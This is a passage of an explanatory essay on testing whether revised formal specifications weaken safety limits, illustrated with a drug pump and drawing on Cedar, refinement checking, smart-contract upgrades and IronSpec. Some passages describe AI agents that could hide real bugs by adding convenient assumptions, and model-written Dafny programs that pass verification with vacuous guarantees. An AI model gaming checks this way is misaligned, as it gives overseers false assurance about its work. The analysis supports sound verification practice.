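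Since November 2023, a related service, IAM Access Analyzer, has been able to check whether a revised policy grants new access. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* demonstrates this with a policy that lets people start and stop a virtual machine only if the machine's owner tag matches their user name. When a new version drops that condition, the check returns FAIL. In the demonstration, the check also runs automatically whenever a developer proposes a change, and a failure appears as a comment on the proposal before anyone merges it. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023), security teams can automatically approve policies that conform to their standards and look more closely at the others. Reviewers of a log could divide their time the same way, although a harmful change can also pass the check.

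The check can also compare each new version with a fixed reference policy, which sets the most that any version may allow. If every revision refines the one before it, the last also refines the first. The fixed reference matters when people sometimes accept a weakening on purpose. Suppose a signing authority raises the hourly ceiling by 5% ten times, each time for a plausible medical reason. The ceiling ends up 63% higher, at about 11.4 mg for the 70 kg patient, although nobody approved a rise of that size. A fixed outer limit of, say, 0.12*w* would have stopped the series at the fourth step.

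The most detailed public account of the method concerns Cedar, an open-source language for access policies that AWS developed. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) use an invented to-do-list application as their example. One rule lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. Someone merges the two into a single rule without intending to change what users can do. The solver returns an intern named aaron, who could see his own lists under the old rules but can't under the new one. Adding one condition to the merged rule fixes the mistake.

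Cedar's designers also had to handle impossible counterexamples. In Cedar, teams can belong to other teams, but never in a circle. Without this rule, the solver could return a counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Applying the rule to all possible teams made the problem undecidable, and the solver sometimes timed out or returned "unknown". Cutler and colleagues instead apply it only to the finite set of people, teams and objects that the policies in question can refer to. They proved on paper that this suffices for a correct answer in every case.

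A comparison of pump specifications would need similar background facts from the world model, for example that a dose is never negative and that a day has 24 hours. If one is missing, the solver may report situations that can't occur.

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar policies from three example applications, and building and solving a formula took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Most of them worked at Amazon and they chose the examples, so other policy sets may take longer. The comparisons are fast partly because the language is restricted. Cedar has no general loops, and its designers left out anything that would have prevented a decidable translation. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that, with such a translation, the answer "unsatisfiable" guarantees that two policy sets are equivalent.

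### Specifications with memory

An access policy is applied to each request separately, whereas the pump's daily limit depends on what the pump did earlier. For systems like the pump, it is natural to compare traces. A trace is the sequence of everything that happens from the start, such as readings, commands and doses. The new specification refines the old one if every trace it allows is also allowed by the old one, a condition called trace inclusion.

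Traces can be endless, so nobody can check them one at a time. Engineers instead describe each specification as a machine that moves from state to state, and they look for a simulation relation, which is a rule that matches states of the new machine with states of the old one. From any pair of matching states, the old machine must be able to take every step the new machine can take, and the two must end up in matching states again. If the machines also start in matching states, the old machine can follow the new one through every step of any trace, however long.

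Derrick, North and Simons (2011), in *Building a refinement checker for Z*, automated this for Z, a notation that describes a system's state and operations in the language of set theory. In their first example, the old specification stores the members of a group as a set with a maximum size, and people can enter and leave. The new one stores the members as a list without repetitions. The rule for matching states is that a list corresponds to the set of its entries. The tool then checks three conditions:

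- Initialisation: every starting state of the new version matches a starting state of the old one. Here, the empty list matches the empty set.
- Applicability: wherever the old version permits an operation, the new version permits it in the matching state.
- Correctness: whatever a new operation does, the old operation could have done, and the resulting states match.

The last two, applicability and correctness, correspond to the two parts of the test. In the standard reading of Z, an operation used outside its permitted conditions may do anything, so applicability corresponds to "A implies A′" and correctness to "A and G′ together imply G".

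The tool passes the combined machine to a model checker, a program that explores every state a finite system can reach. Derrick and colleagues make the system finite by limiting whole numbers to 0 through 4 and, by default, a set of possible people to three members. A pass is therefore a proof for very small groups and only an indication for larger ones. A check on this scale could miss an error in a pump specification that appears only at the fifth dose.

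Their second example shows how hard the matching rule can be to find. One specification describes a theatre box office that sets aside a particular ticket when a customer books, while the other describes one that only records the booking and picks a ticket when the customer arrives. In earlier work, Derrick and Graeme Smith had translated both specifications for the model checker by hand, and the matching rule that seemed obvious failed. They had to correct the specification as well as the rule before the check succeeded. The automatic version explored 6,072 states, compared with 8,544 for the manual one.

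A check that fails with one matching rule does not show that the new specification is weaker, since a different rule might work. Some true refinements need a second type of relation, which works backwards from the end of a step, and this tool doesn't check it. So when a check fails, a reviewer should look for a trace that the new specification allows and the old one forbids before accusing anyone of weakening the text.

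### What software can decide, and at what cost

All the pump comparisons above use linear arithmetic, in which formulas add unknowns, compare them, and multiply them by fixed numbers. Known algorithms can always determine whether such a formula has a solution. In the worst case, their running time grows exponentially with the number of either-or choices. But modern solvers handle many formulas with thousands of unknowns, and the calendar-day example has 48.

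The problem becomes much harder when a specification multiplies two unknowns, as it might need to do to compute a dose from the flow rate and the concentration in the syringe. For real numbers, an algorithm still exists, but it can be too slow to be useful. For whole numbers, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can settle every case.

For machines with finitely many states, software can always decide trace inclusion. If the old machine is deterministic, meaning that each history leads to exactly one state, the check is fast, and its running time grows roughly with the product of the two machines' sizes. Otherwise, the usual method tracks every set of states the old machine might be in, and for a machine with *n* states there can be up to 2ⁿ such sets. Searching for a simulation relation is much faster but can fail even when trace inclusion holds.

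The number of states is often the larger obstacle. A machine that records only whether the pump ran in each of the last 24 hours has 2²⁴ states, or about 17 million. If it records this for each minute of those 24 hours, it has 2¹⁴⁴⁰ states, a number with 434 digits. Model checkers can sometimes handle such systems by describing huge sets of states with a single formula.

Coarser time steps can hide a weakening. Suppose a revision changed the hourly limit from "any hour" to "clock hour". The pump could then deliver 7 mg in the last ten minutes of one clock hour and another 7 mg in the first ten minutes of the next, giving the patient 14 mg in twenty minutes. A model that only counts doses per clock hour can't distinguish the two limits, so the comparison would find no difference between the specifications.

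If a specification can be any computer program or can refer to unlimited data, no algorithm can always correctly determine whether the new one is at least as strict as the old one. A tool can then check up to some bound, use a person's help with the proof, or return "unknown". An automatic process should treat "unknown" or a timeout as a failed check and refer the entry to a person. Otherwise an attacker could get a weakened specification through by making it too complicated to compare.

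A signing authority could avoid much of this difficulty by following Cedar's example and accepting only specifications written in a language that guarantees software can finish comparing them. The pump's limits could be written in such a language. A rule that depends on a detailed simulation of the patient's metabolism probably couldn't, and the authority would have to choose between a more realistic rule and one that software can compare.

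### Upgrades that must pass a check first

Reviewers of a log would normally run these checks after an approval appears. In another design, a revision takes effect only after passing them. The best-documented examples are prototypes for smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Users can't normally change a contract's code once it is running, even to fix a bug. A common workaround is a fixed front contract that forwards every call to a replaceable one. But whoever controls the replacement has great power over other people's money, much as the holder of an approval key has power over pumps.

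In *Specification is Law*, Antonino, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) put a "trusted deployer" between the developers and the blockchain. A developer submits a specification with the first version of the code, and that specification stays fixed for the life of the contract. For each upgrade, the deployer runs solc-verify, a program that checks code against written conditions, and installs the new code only if the check succeeds. The front contract accepts upgrades only from the deployer's address. Anyone can ask the deployer whether it installed a given contract and which specification applies. The deployer runs outside the blockchain because checking a proof obligation takes more computation than Ethereum allows in a single block.

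The researchers tried this on real code from 12 public repositories. For ERC20, the usual standard for interchangeable tokens, they examined 32 versions. The tool passed 24, reported errors in seven, and failed to reach a result for one. Each check took between one and about nine seconds on a laptop. One reported error was in the code of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. ERC20 lets an owner give someone else a spending allowance, which each payment should reduce. Uniswap's code left the allowance unchanged if it was set to the largest possible number. Token developers often do this deliberately to grant an unlimited allowance, so people still had to decide whether this departure from the specification was a bug.

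The 2022 design compares new code with an old specification, so it doesn't cover a change to the specification. *Safe evolution of smart contracts*, by Sampaio, Antonino and colleagues, describes a successor that does. Each upgrade includes both a specification and code, and the deployer accepts them only if the code satisfies the new specification and the new specification refines the one in force. Developers may therefore relax the conditions for calling a function or promise more about its result, but not the reverse.

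If the new version stores its data differently, the developer also has to supply a function that translates new states into old ones. A wrong translation of internal data usually just makes the check fail, but a wrong translation of something that matters outside the program can be dangerous. Suppose a revised pump specification counts motor turns instead of milligrams and allows 70 turns an hour. With a translation of 0.1 mg per turn, it passes the check against the old limit of 7 mg an hour. If a turn really delivers 0.2 mg, the patient can get 14 mg an hour. A reviewer therefore has to examine the translation as carefully as the specification, especially since the person who wants the upgrade writes both.

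There is less evidence for the successor. Sampaio and colleagues list four cases that involve changed data or added functions. Each check took between five and eight seconds, and the tool found an error in all four cases. The method doesn't yet handle loops, and it guarantees a function's result only if the function finishes. Both designs also require everyone to trust the deployer. Antonino and colleagues were working on a version that would run in protected hardware.

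### An added assumption needs its own test

Revisions like the pump's sensor revision are probably common, because adding an assumption is the easiest way to make a failed proof succeed. If the controller gives an overdose when the sensor is faulty, the developer can either repair the controller or add an assumption that the sensor works, and the proof checker will accept the proof in both cases.

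*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system where AI agents propose conditions for each function of a program and a model checker tests them. In one example, a function reads four bytes from memory. An agent first proposes only that the memory address must not be empty. The model checker finds a counterexample in which fewer than four readable bytes follow the address. The agent then requires four readable bytes, and the counterexample disappears. This requirement is legitimate because the code that calls the function always checks the length first. But an agent could hide a real bug in the same way, by assuming that nobody ever triggers it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the disappearance of a counterexample "carries no information on its own". The model checker can't distinguish the two cases because it examines the function without its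 callers.

They therefore require four things of any added condition:

- It excludes the counterexample in question.
- At least one situation still satisfies it.
- It excludes no other counterexample, unless a separate check has found that one to be unrealistic.
- None of the known callers violates it.

Their tool enforces the last of these by using the model checker to test whether any known caller can break the new condition. It does not check the third, because the condition may exclude counterexamples that the model checker never listed. In a test on 600 functions from an operating system written largely by AI, the agents went through 611 rounds of refinement, and the tool rejected 95 proposed conditions.

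Comparing the new specification with the old one would flag the sensor assumption in any case, but it wouldn't show whether the assumption is reasonable. The pump's surroundings correspond to a function's callers, so the reviewer has to find out whether a pump can ever run with a faulty sensor. A single incident in hospital records can refute the assumption, but the records can't prove it even if they contain no such incident. Similarly, Sun and colleagues can check only the callers they know about, and an outside program may still call the function with too few bytes.

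The pump's design could provide better evidence. Suppose it has a circuit that cuts power to the motor while the sensor reports a fault. If the reviewer adds this fact to the world model, the solver can no longer choose 50 mg with a faulty sensor, and the revision counts as a refinement after all. The result then depends on the circuit working, which someone has to test on a real pump.

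## What does such a check miss, and what does it flag wrongly?

Comparing two specifications shows only whether the new one allows anything the old one forbade. The check can therefore pass a revision that harms patients and flag one that every doctor on the ward wants.

### A pump that never gives a dose

Suppose a revision lowers the drug pump's hourly ceiling from 0.10*w* mg to zero. The revised specification allows nothing that the old one prohibited, so it is a refinement. A controller that never runs the motor satisfies it but leaves the patient untreated.

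The check misses this because the pump's specification contains only upper limits. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains the standard distinction between safety and liveness. A safety property rules out a "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and nothing later can undo, such as giving a 70 kg patient 8 mg in an hour. A liveness property requires a "good thing" that always remains possible, such as an eventual response to every request.

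"The pump eventually delivers the prescribed dose" is a liveness property, and no finite record can refute it because the dose might still come. A deadline works better because a finite record can show that it was missed. If the specification requires at least 0.01*w* mg within ten minutes of the nurse's command, ten minutes without a dose violate it. A revision that drops this minimum allows records that the original ruled out, and the solver finds one.

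An author can still keep the minimum and set the ceiling to zero. No pump can meet both requirements, so the hospital has none it can use. The comparison still passes, because a specification that forbids everything also forbids whatever the old one forbade. Authors can make this kind of mistake without noticing. In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin (2009) recall a well-known example, a database of people to which nobody can add an entry because every new person needs a father and a mother already in the database, which starts out empty.

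### Flaws that later versions inherit

If the first author typed 0.10*w* instead of 0.010*w*, a revision to 0.09*w* passes the check as an improvement, although it allows nine times the intended dose.

Gaps persist in the same way. The pump's specification requires nothing for a patient of 35 kg, and Jaeger and Hardin show how a malicious developer could use such a gap. In their example, the specification for a file-reading command covers only files that exist. The malicious program handles those files correctly, but when someone asks for a missing file, it creates a hidden file that only the attacker can read and puts a confidential value in it. This satisfies the specification, which has no rule for missing files.

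Jaeger and Hardin recommend specifications that cover every case and require a harmless response in the unexpected ones. For the pump, the author could add that the motor stops if the weight is outside 40 to 150 kg. The check accepts this revision because it is a refinement, but it would never have reported the missing case.

A specification can also allow violations between two observations. Jaeger and Hardin specify an airlock whose two doors must never be open together. In the B method, the formal method they use, such a condition has to hold only before and after each command. A malicious version of "open door 1" can therefore open the second door too, wait, and lock it again before the command ends. If an author wrote a limit on the pump's flow rate this way, the pump could exceed it during a command.

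### Changes to the world model

Suppose someone adds "The pump cannot exceed 5 mg an hour" to the world model. The specification and its hash stay the same, but for every patient of 50 kg or more, the hourly limit now follows from the world model, whatever the controller does. To prove the daily limit of 84 mg for a 70 kg patient, the developer only has to limit the motor to 16 hours in every 24, because 16 × 5 = 80 mg. If the motor can actually deliver 20 mg an hour, the patient can get 320 mg in a day even though the proof contains no error.

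The false line can also make the comparison wrong. If reviewers include it in the background facts they give the solver, the solver will accept a revision that deletes the hourly limit for patients over 50 kg.

A better method treats each version's world model as part of its assumption. If W is the old model and W′ the new one, the reviewer compares "A and W" with "A′ and W′". The solver then returns the case of a 70 kg patient who receives 20 mg in an hour, which the old model allows and the new one rules out. However, this comparison also flags true additions to the model, such as the circuit that cuts the motor's power during a sensor fault. Someone has to measure a real pump to determine whether an added line is true.

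A contradictory world model is worse than a false one, because every statement follows from a contradiction. No program can detect every contradiction. Jaeger and Hardin wrote two small specifications in B, one with a variable that equals both 0 and 1, the other with a function on the natural numbers that decreases forever. Each also contains the claim that 0 = 1. According to Jaeger and Hardin, most B tools will report both as "100% proven". The tools don't check whether suitable values exist until somebody writes an implementation, and some security certifications require a formal specification but not a formal implementation.

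People also introduce contradictions by mistake. Someone describing a cryptographic hash function might write that no two texts share a hash. But there are infinitely many texts and only finitely many hashes of a fixed length, so this statement contradicts the rest of the model. If both versions use the contradictory model as background, the solver can't find a counterexample to anything, and every revision passes. If the world model is inside the assumption instead, a contradiction introduced by a revision is noticeable because the new version then allows every dose.

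### The refinement paradox

Some revisions are harmful even though each treatment they allow is fine on its own. Suppose the pump's display shows the flow rate to one decimal place, and the specification lets a rate of 5.25 appear as either 5.2 or 5.3. A revision then makes the display round up if the patient's confidential record lists HIV and down if it doesn't. The old specification allowed both numbers, so the revision is a refinement. But a visitor who knows the rule and the exact rate can now tell from the display whether the patient has HIV.

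Under the old specification, four situations were possible:

- HIV, display 5.2
- HIV, display 5.3
- no HIV, display 5.2
- no HIV, display 5.3

The revision keeps the second and third, neither of which is a problem alone. The leak comes from the two missing situations, which made each number compatible with both diagnoses.

Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. In *Information Flow, Distributed Systems, and Refinement, by Example*, Guttman traces it through Carroll Morgan to J. Jacob, who didn't use the name. Clarkson and Schneider explain it by distinguishing two kinds of requirement. A reviewer can check a dose limit one run at a time, so removing runs never breaks it, but secrecy depends on which runs are possible together, so removing some can break it. They call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty and show that refinement always preserves exactly those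 hyperproperties that are "subset-closed", meaning that if a set of runs satisfies the requirement, so does every subset.

A limit on the mean response time over all runs, which Clarkson and Schneider also discuss, has the same problem as secrecy. If a hospital requires its pumps to respond to an alarm within one second on average, a revision that removes only fast runs can break this rule without adding any slow ones.

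Strictly speaking, the old pump specification was already flawed because it never required secrecy. Even before the revision, a controller with a valid proof could have leaked the diagnosis. Jaeger and Hardin show how much an attacker can extract from a choice that looks trivial. Their login program returns a list of accounts in an unspecified order. A malicious version sorts the list forwards if the administrator's password comes before a guess that the attacker controls, and backwards otherwise. Each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so about 40 calls can find one password among a trillion.

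### Stronger checks and their costs

The simplest remedy is to leave no choice in anything an outsider can see. In Guttman's account, A. W. Roscoe, with J. Woodcock and L. Wulf, proposed calling a system secure if it looks deterministic to the outsider once the secret activity is hidden. No refinement can then introduce a leak, because no choice is left that could depend on a secret. For the pump, the author could write "always round halves up".

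This gets harder as the specification grows. Jaeger and Hardin consider it impractical to specify every visible detail completely. Software can't decide in general whether an author has done so. A specification that was complete for a set may also become incomplete once somebody stores the set as an ordered list. Timing is a visible detail too. In one of their examples, the list of accounts is fixed, but the program waits 10 or 20 units of time depending on the password. Guttman also points out that people rarely want complete secrecy. A nurse may need a drug warning that depends on the diagnosis, so the author has to state exactly which information may reach whom.

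Reviewers can also check secrecy directly by comparing runs. The software simulates two copies of the pump with the same weight, commands and flow rate but different diagnoses, and searches for a moment when the displays differ. This turns a question about pairs of runs into an ordinary search for a bad state. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same method works with *k* copies for every safety hyperproperty that at most *k* runs can refute. However, adding the second copy increases the number of states in the hour-by-hour pump model from about 17 million to about 281 trillion.

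That test would reject a pump that rounds at random, although random rounding reveals nothing. Permitting such a pump takes a requirement of the form "for every run, there is another run with a different diagnosis and the same display". Software can check whether a finite system meets such a requirement, but each switch between "for every" and "there is" can make the calculation exponentially larger. *AutoHyper* (2023), which describes a tool for such checks, found milder growth on randomly generated formulas with up to four switches.

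Realistic systems remain difficult to check. *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) improves on that tool, in some cases by orders of magnitude. In one of its examples, the model of a small program with a secret PIN of only three bits has 9,342 states when the tool lists every combination, and 731 with the new method. Other tools handle larger systems by searching only up to a fixed number of steps, but they generally can't prove that there is no leak. A tool may well find a leak in the pump's display, but someone who reads "no leak found" in a log of approvals needs to check how far the tool searched.

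*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also makes refinement itself stricter, for operating systems that run several programs at once. In its example, program 1 is allowed to send information to program 2 but not to receive any from it. A faulty "send" command returns an error code that shows program 1 whether program 2's message queue is full, so program 2 can signal to program 1 by emptying its queue or letting it fill up. Ordinary refinement accepts the faulty command if the rule for matching old and new states compares only the messages and ignores the error code.

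The stricter version lets a step reveal something only if the matching step in the specification does too, and only if the security policy treats both steps alike. With this method, Sun, Zhao and colleagues found two hidden channels in ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems on multicore processors. Earlier work had already reported both in the single-core version. They say the stricter check added little proof work in their two case studies, but they worked in a proof assistant, and their method doesn't cover timing leaks.

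In *Pop-Refinement* (Coglio, 2025), the specification describes a set of permitted programs instead of a set of permitted runs, and each revision narrows that set. If the first version permits only programs that keep the diagnosis secret, so does every later version, including the last one, which permits exactly one program. This method requires reasoning about the text of programs inside a proof assistant, which is much more work than sending a formula to a solver.

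### Harmless changes that fail the check

A failed comparison usually means that the new text allows something the old text didn't. The solver's result is then correct, but the alarm is still false if the revision does no harm. Suppose a clinical trial shows that patients in severe pain need 0.12*w* mg an hour and tolerate it well. A revision that allows this dose fails the check. If the original author mistakenly typed a ceiling of 0.01*w*, the correction fails too, even though patients suffer until it takes effect.

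A revision can also be safer overall and still fail the check. The old specification lets a 70 kg patient receive the full hourly limit of 7 mg within a minute. A revision might replace that limit with 0.03*w mg in any fifteen minutes, or 2.1 mg for this patient. This prevents the sudden large dose but allows 8.4 mg over an hour, so neither version refines the other. Doctors can decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile, but the solver can only supply an example of what each version allows and the other forbids.

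Timeouts cause another kind of false alarm. Since reviewers have to treat "unknown" as a failure, a complicated formula can fail even when its author is honest. A specification based on a detailed model of the patient's metabolism might time out at every revision, even if the author only corrected a unit. The author may then simplify the model to get a result, and the simpler model may describe the patient less accurately.

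When a new specification uses different terms from the old one, someone has to write a mapping between them by hand before software can compare the two. Suppose the new pump has two syringes, while the old specification refers only to "the dose". Without a mapping, the software can't relate the two texts, so even a stricter specification fails the check. A mapping that leaves something out can let a weaker specification pass, as the wrong conversion from motor turns to milligrams did. If the mapping equates "the dose" with the output of the first syringe, the new specification can keep every old limit for that syringe and set none for the second. It would then allow a 70 kg patient to get 7 mg an hour from the first syringe and any amount from the second.

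The message queue shows the same danger, because the mapping that let the leak through left out the error code. A program can list every quantity in the new specification that the mapping doesn't use, and that list would include the second syringe. But a person has to decide which omissions matter, because a good mapping also leaves things out, such as the color of a warning light.

### Fifteen steps of five percent

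Some weakenings are justified, so a signing authority has to be able to approve them despite the alarm. An attacker can exploit this by requesting small weakenings one after another. The table extends the earlier series of 5% increases in the hourly ceiling to fifteen steps, again for a 70 kg patient.

| Approved steps | Ceiling (mg an hour) | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the first version |
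|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.35 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 8.93 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 11.40 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 14.55 | 5% | 108% |

After fifteen 5% increases, the ceiling is about 2.08 times its original value (1.05¹⁵). A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it gets the same modest alarm each time. This can happen without an attacker, because fifteen committees could each accept a small rise for a sensible reason and assume that the previous ceiling had a comfortable margin.

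Also comparing each version with a fixed baseline, like AWS's reference policy, exposes the total rise. The first version is an easy baseline to identify, but if it was too strict, every later version fails and people learn to ignore the alarm. A better baseline is a version that doctors examined from scratch, or an outer limit that they derive from clinical evidence, such as the highest dose that trials have shown to be tolerable.

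The baseline will need to change at some point, and whoever can change it can repeat the gradual increase in larger steps. If the authority resets it after every five steps, each baseline is only 28% above the previous one, but three resets lead to the same 14.55 mg. The log should therefore record a change of baseline as a separate kind of approval, with its own medical justification and a comparison with all earlier baselines.

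Percentages don't catch every gradual change. An author can raise the lower weight limit from 40 kg to 42, then 44, and eventually 60. A 55 kg patient then has no protection, even though the dose ceiling hasn't changed. A comparison with the baseline shows this loss immediately. It would also detect a drift that alternates between the hourly limit, the daily limit and the world model, if the baseline includes the old world model and definitions as well as the text.

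### Can anyone write harm as a formula?

All of these checks need a formal specification related to the harm people fear. For a drug pump, milligrams per hour are a reasonable substitute for harm. Andrew Dickson disagrees with Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, about whether anything similar exists for the worst dangers of AI.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. For example, engineers formally verified that software on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one estimate that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect verification would leave the other 80%. Companies have also invested millions of dollars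 in verification for self-driving cars, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson argues that if such proofs were practical, some would already exist, because they would be so valuable.

He thinks even an approximate model is out of reach for the gravest threats. Predicting what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers reached the limit of the available methods by simulating twenty minutes in the life of one minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need accurate data about its starting state, and a Google project that mapped just a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Misinformation may be harder still to model, since a genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly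 says that a formal test for whether DNA is harmful would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but sees little evidence that it will help with models and specifications. He also asks how anyone would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden circuit changes or manufacturing defects. His answer is continuous physical inspection, with access to the hardware designs and source code.

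Omohundro's main reply is that engineers can design systems whose safety is provable instead of having to verify arbitrary ones, just as chip designers follow rules that make a chip's behavior predictable. He believes the laws of physics that govern everyday life are completely known, and says every engineering discipline has formal models of its field. Other participants doubted that these models connect as neatly as he suggests, because engineers rely on separate approximations and measurements for each application.

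Omohundro says that critics have misread the DNA proposal. A biosafety board would list permitted sequences, and the synthesizer would provably refuse everything else, so nobody is asking for a program that decides which sequences are harmful. A reader of Dickson's post similarly objected that the proposals concern narrow questions, such as whether a machine can produce certain known pathogens. Omohundro expects the first formal rules to be digital versions of existing ones, like those for biohazard laboratories. He accepts that formal methods are laborious today but expects AI to make them much less so. He argues that in the meantime powerful AI systems will find and exploit every weakness in systems without proofs, so the difficulty of verification is no reason to do without it.

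Tegmark's figures for AI-written programs with proofs support Omohundro on the effort needed to prove things, but they are weak evidence about the effort needed to model a human body. On the whole, Dickson's case is strong against specifications that use the word "harm" and much weaker against those that only require a machine to follow a list. His question about the physical machine applies to both. A further objection from the same discussion is that a program may send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and no list can include bugs that nobody has found.

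If Dickson is right, auditors should distrust any approval that claims to rule out harm in general. They would treat its probability of failure as an estimate, ask for the measurements behind the world model, and spend much of their effort inspecting machines. If Omohundro is right, auditors could concentrate on short, concrete rules, and software could show them every sequence a revision adds to the synthesizer's list.

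Each added sequence weakens the specification, whether it belongs to a vaccine or a toxin, so the solver flags both in the same way. Under Omohundro's design, the biosafety board has to tell them apart, using the incomplete knowledge of microbiology that Hatfield-Dodds describes. A saboteur would try to influence the board, or submit, months apart, two harmless-looking sequences that a laboratory can join into a dangerous one.

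## Which tests can show that a specification is too weak, without an older version to compare?

The pump's first specification has no older version to compare against, and for later specifications, the comparison is only as reliable as the review the older version received. In both cases, a reviewer must check whether the specification forbids what its author meant to forbid. No program can settle that, because the intention exists only in people's minds and in ordinary prose, but software can still find many specifications that forbid less than the author intended.

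Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, adapted software testing methods to this problem. They tested 14 specifications, six from real verified systems, and found ten bugs, including at least one in each of the six.

### Does the specification exclude anything?

A vacuity check looks for specifications that are satisfied trivially. For the pump, a reviewer can put these questions to the solver:

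- Can the assumption hold? The solver looks for a situation that fits both the assumption and the world model, and a 70 kg patient will do. But if an imported library says that every patient weighs less than 30 kg, nobody fits the range from 40 to 150 kg, and every controller passes.
- Does each limit exclude anything? The solver looks for a situation that breaks the daily limit but obeys the hourly one. One exists, because 0.06*w* mg every hour adds up to 1.44*w* in a day. If the author had typed 12*w* instead of 1.2*w*, there would be none, since the hourly ceiling already keeps the daily total to 2.4*w*.
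- Can any pump comply? The solver looks for doses that satisfy the guarantee after a nurse has asked for one.

A reviewer who checked the whole guarantee at once would miss the 12*w typo, because the hourly ceiling still excludes many behaviors. The pump with a ceiling of zero must also give a minimum dose on command, but the solver can satisfy that specification with a day on which no nurse gives a command, so the reviewer has to require at least one. Strictly, the reviewer should check whether a compliant response exists for every possible series of commands, which is a much harder problem.

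Partial vacuity can let a security flaw pass verification. Goldweber and colleagues cite Notional Finance, a company that discovered in January 2022 that someone could spend the same money twice in its verified smart contract. Part of the specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had missed the vacuity.

A program can find some gaps without a solver by listing which quantities appear in each line. Suppose the pump also writes every dose into the patient's chart, but the guarantee limits only the dose. A pump could then deliver 7 mg and record zero, and the next nurse might give more. IronSpec's sanity checker would give a medium warning here, because part of the output has no condition. It gives its highest warning only when a guarantee leaves out the input or the output entirely.

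This simple tool gave the first hint of half of IronSpec's ten bugs. Two were in an AWS encryption library. Its specification would have accepted an encryption function that returns a single zero byte for every message. The actual program seemed correct, but a later version could have been wrong and still had a valid proof.

Checks like this also show that a "verified" program can guarantee very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a language model solves small programming tasks in Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at one set of tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no guarantee about their result, and only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a rule in the separate specification. The method itself wasn't defective, because it put the expected answers into tests that run later. Dafny assumes such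 tests will pass when it verifies a program.

A good specification can fail the reference check because an author can write a good guarantee without naming a separate rule, and a weak one can pass because the named rule may always be true. In Vempaty and colleagues' system, every program passed the reference check, but 11.5% of the programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests.

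### Proofs about single cases

The reviewer needs examples of good and bad treatment to detect a ceiling that is merely too high, because vacuity checks don't detect it. IronSpec's specification-testing proofs turn each example into a small claim about the specification, which the solver tries to prove without needing a controller.

| Claim about the pump's specification | Result |
|---|---|
| It rejects 8 mg in an hour for a 70 kg patient | Proved |
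| It accepts 5 mg an hour for ten hours for a 70 kg patient | Proved |
| Its assumption covers a 45 kg patient | Proved |
| It rejects 10 mg in an hour for a 35 kg patient | Not proved |

When a proof fails, the reviewer tries to prove the opposite. Here the solver can prove that the specification accepts 10 mg in an hour for the 35 kg patient, which exposes the gap for patients under 40 kg. If the solver can prove neither claim, it probably needs help with the proof. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 such proofs for small specifications of their own, and 21 needed help, on average less than two extra lines.

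The claims should cover acceptable treatments as well as overdoses, because otherwise a maximum dose of zero would pass. A single claim can also cover a whole range, such as every weight from 40 to 150 kg.

The most instructive case was QBFT, a protocol that lets computers on a blockchain agree on the next block even if some of them cheat. Its world model describes what a cheating computer can do. Test proofs showed that the model wrongly stopped cheaters from forwarding some signatures they had received. When the researchers removed this restriction, the proof of the whole system failed. The model also let cheaters use honest computers' signatures that they had never received, and an underspecified function caused a related problem. The original proof had passed because the errors cancelled out. A reviewer of the pump could have the same problem if a false limit on the motor's speed hid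 a dose ceiling that was far too high.

### Small changes to the specification

Mutation testing starts from a controller that already has a valid proof. Suppose the author wrote the limit as "if the pump is in automatic mode and the sensor reports OK, it delivers at most 0.10*w* mg in any hour", and the controller obeys the limit at all times. The software changes one detail of the specification at a time, for instance "and" to "or", and puts each altered version through three steps:

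- It discards the version if it is no stricter than the original.
- It discards the version if the change made it vacuous.
- It runs the controller's proof again, against the altered version.

The version with "or" survives because the controller still satisfies it. That version is stricter, since the limit applies even when only one of the two conditions holds, so the original specification allows something the controller never does. The solver can supply an example, such as 50 mg in an hour in automatic mode with a faulty sensor, and the reviewer decides whether the author meant to permit that.

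In IronSpec's experiments, 61 altered versions survived, and the researchers judged 13 of them false alarms. The survivors led to two of the ten bugs. One was in daisy-nfsd, a verified file server. Its specification would have accepted a server that answers every write request with an error, much like the pump that never gives a dose. Finding and confirming this bug took one to two hours, although none of the researchers was an expert in the system.

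| Technique | What it needs | Bugs it first pointed to | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanity checker | The specification | 5 | A logic solver, the Ethereum 2.0 specification, AWS's encryption library |
| Specification-testing proofs | The specification and a reviewer's examples | 3 | QBFT |
| Mutation | A program with a valid proof | 2 | A protocol for shared Ethereum validators, daisy-nfsd |

Reviewers also used test proofs to confirm the bugs in the other two rows. The developers agreed that all ten were real, but nobody knows how many the tools missed. For the central safety rules of the two blockchain protocols, no mutants survived. That may mean the rules are good, or only that these changes didn't reveal their flaws.

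### Random wrong answers

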